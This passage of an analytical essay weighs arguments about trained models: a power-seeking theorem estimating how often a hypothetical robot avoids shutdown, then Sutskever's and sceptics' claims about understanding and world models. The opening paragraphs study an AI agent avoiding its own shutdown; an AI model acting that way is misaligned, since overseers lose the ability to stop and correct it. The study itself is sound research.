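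Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address the choice of reward by considering all the goals consistent with an agent's training rewards. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals and pursues it in a new situation. If the robot never reached any of the four final states in training, rearranging their values does not change its training score, so all 24 arrangements fit the training rewards equally well. If the robot is equally likely to have learned any of them, and acts optimally on the one it learned, it has a 75% chance of avoiding shutdown.

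The conclusion now depends on two claims about inductive bias rather than on how the developers would reward these states. The first is that training produces an agent with a consistent goal, and the second is that training doesn't favour goals in which shutdown is acceptable. If each arrangement that ranks shutdown highest were ten times as likely as each of the others, the robot would avoid shutdown only 23% of the time.

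The experiments on goal misgeneralisation give some support to the claim about consistent goals, because the agents competently pursued goals that fitted their training rewards. But they count against an even spread of goals. The maze agents usually went by colour instead of shape, so training was much more likely to produce some of the fitting goals than others. We would need to know whether training is similarly biased about shutdown, and in which direction, which the theorem doesn't establish. The premise also stops holding if developers include shutdown in training, because the training rewards then distinguish between the arrangements.

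### From perfect prediction to understanding

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. In a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang the same year, he gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit on the last page. He argued that a model must understand the plot to predict the name.

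One argument that current models understand text has three steps. A perfect predictor would have to use everything in the text that bears on the next word. Current models predict text very well. Therefore, they understand what the text is about. The second step moves from the population-loss optimum to networks whose excess loss over that optimum is unknown.

Failing to identify the culprit in a detective novel adds very little to a model's loss. If six suspects seem equally plausible, the model loses log 6, or 1.8 nats, on the single token that names the culprit. In a novel of 130,000 tokens, this adds 0.000014 nats to the average loss per token. A model that can't solve any detective novel could still be extremely close to the population optimum.

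We also can't assume that a real model has every ability a perfect predictor would need. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its prime factors. A perfect predictor would have to factor the products, which nobody knows how to do efficiently for very large numbers. Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't manage this for large primes. He uses the example to show that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it.

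Sutskever's argument is stronger if it accounts for how often a regularity affects prediction. If not having learned some regularity raises the loss by an average of 1 nat on 10% of tokens, a model with an excess loss below 0.1 nats must have learned at least part of it. This supports his conclusion for grammar and very common facts about the world, but gives little support for rare facts or long chains of reasoning, which affect few tokens. Better evidence for these comes from separate tests, such as giving the model new detective stories to solve, and from studies of its activations.

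Sutskever also suggested that next-token prediction could lead to abilities beyond those of any human writer. He thought there was a good chance that a sufficiently capable model, asked what a person with exceptional insight would do, could extrapolate to an answer even if no such person exists. This argument, too, moves from one optimum to another, in this case from population loss to task performance. If no such person has ever written anything, the source contains none of their answers, and low population loss doesn't limit the errors in the model's replies. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the model's inductive bias extends human insight in the right direction. Sutskever said he expected this but didn't derive it from the loss.

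### Sceptical versions

Sceptics make similar moves in the opposite direction. One common argument is that a language model only fits its data and therefore has no world model. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), often cited for this argument, describes a language model as stitching together sequences of words according to how they combine in its training data, without reference to meaning.

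Neither a perfect fit to the training set nor minimal population loss implies a world model. Training selects for low loss, which a network may achieve with or without a world model. The argument's mistake is to infer that the network has no world model from the fact that low loss doesn't require one.

An argument that a network lacks a world model because it was trained to fit its data would need the premise that training prefers solutions without one, and the evidence on this is mixed. All three taxi models fitted their data well, but Beckmann and colleagues found a good map only in the one trained on random walks. So we can't tell from a network's fit to its data whether it has a world model.

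The sceptic's claim that a large language model "only fits its data" is doubtful if it means that the model has memorised its training text, because the estimated storage capacity of such models is far too small. The more serious version of the claim, which limited capacity does not rule out, is that the model's low loss comes from shallow statistical regularities.

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues instead that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, which involves a relation to something outside language. This claim would apply even to a system at the exact population-loss optimum, so it doesn't depend on treating one optimum as another, and low loss can't refute it.

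Their best-known illustration, though, depends on the choice of optimum. An octopus listens to two people who communicate through an underwater cable, and learns to predict their replies well enough to impersonate one of them. Then the other person, who has only sticks, asks for help against a bear, and the octopus can't give useful advice. If the earlier conversations contained nothing of this kind, low loss on them didn't measure how well the octopus would handle such a request. The example shows that a good predictor of a narrow source can fail outside it, but not whether the same holds for a model trained on a corpus that contains many discussions of bears, sticks and emergencies.

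Another sceptical argument is that if a model can't do some simple task, its loss can't be near the minimum. Suppose a language model always gets the product of two five-digit numbers wrong. If every such product in its training distribution is correct, a model at the exact optimum would get them right, so this model isn't at the optimum. But its loss may still be very close to the minimum, because such products are rare in text and mistakes on them barely affect the average loss.

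A model that fails at a task may still be at the exact optimum. If 30% of the sums in the source are wrong, a perfect model of the source that samples its answers will be wrong 30% of the time. If the source contains no questions of a certain kind, a perfect model may give any answer to them, as with detours in a model trained only on shortest routes. A system can also fail because it uses the right probabilities badly, like the one that sampled its bets on the coin.

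The argument works if the failures are frequent enough in the training distribution. For example, failures that add an average of 2 nats of loss on 5% of tokens imply an excess loss of at least 0.1 nats per token overall. The added loss is easy to measure when only one answer can occur, because it depends only on the probability the model gives that answer. Estimating how often the failures occur is usually harder, because it requires access to the training data and a way to recognise all the places where the same ability matters.
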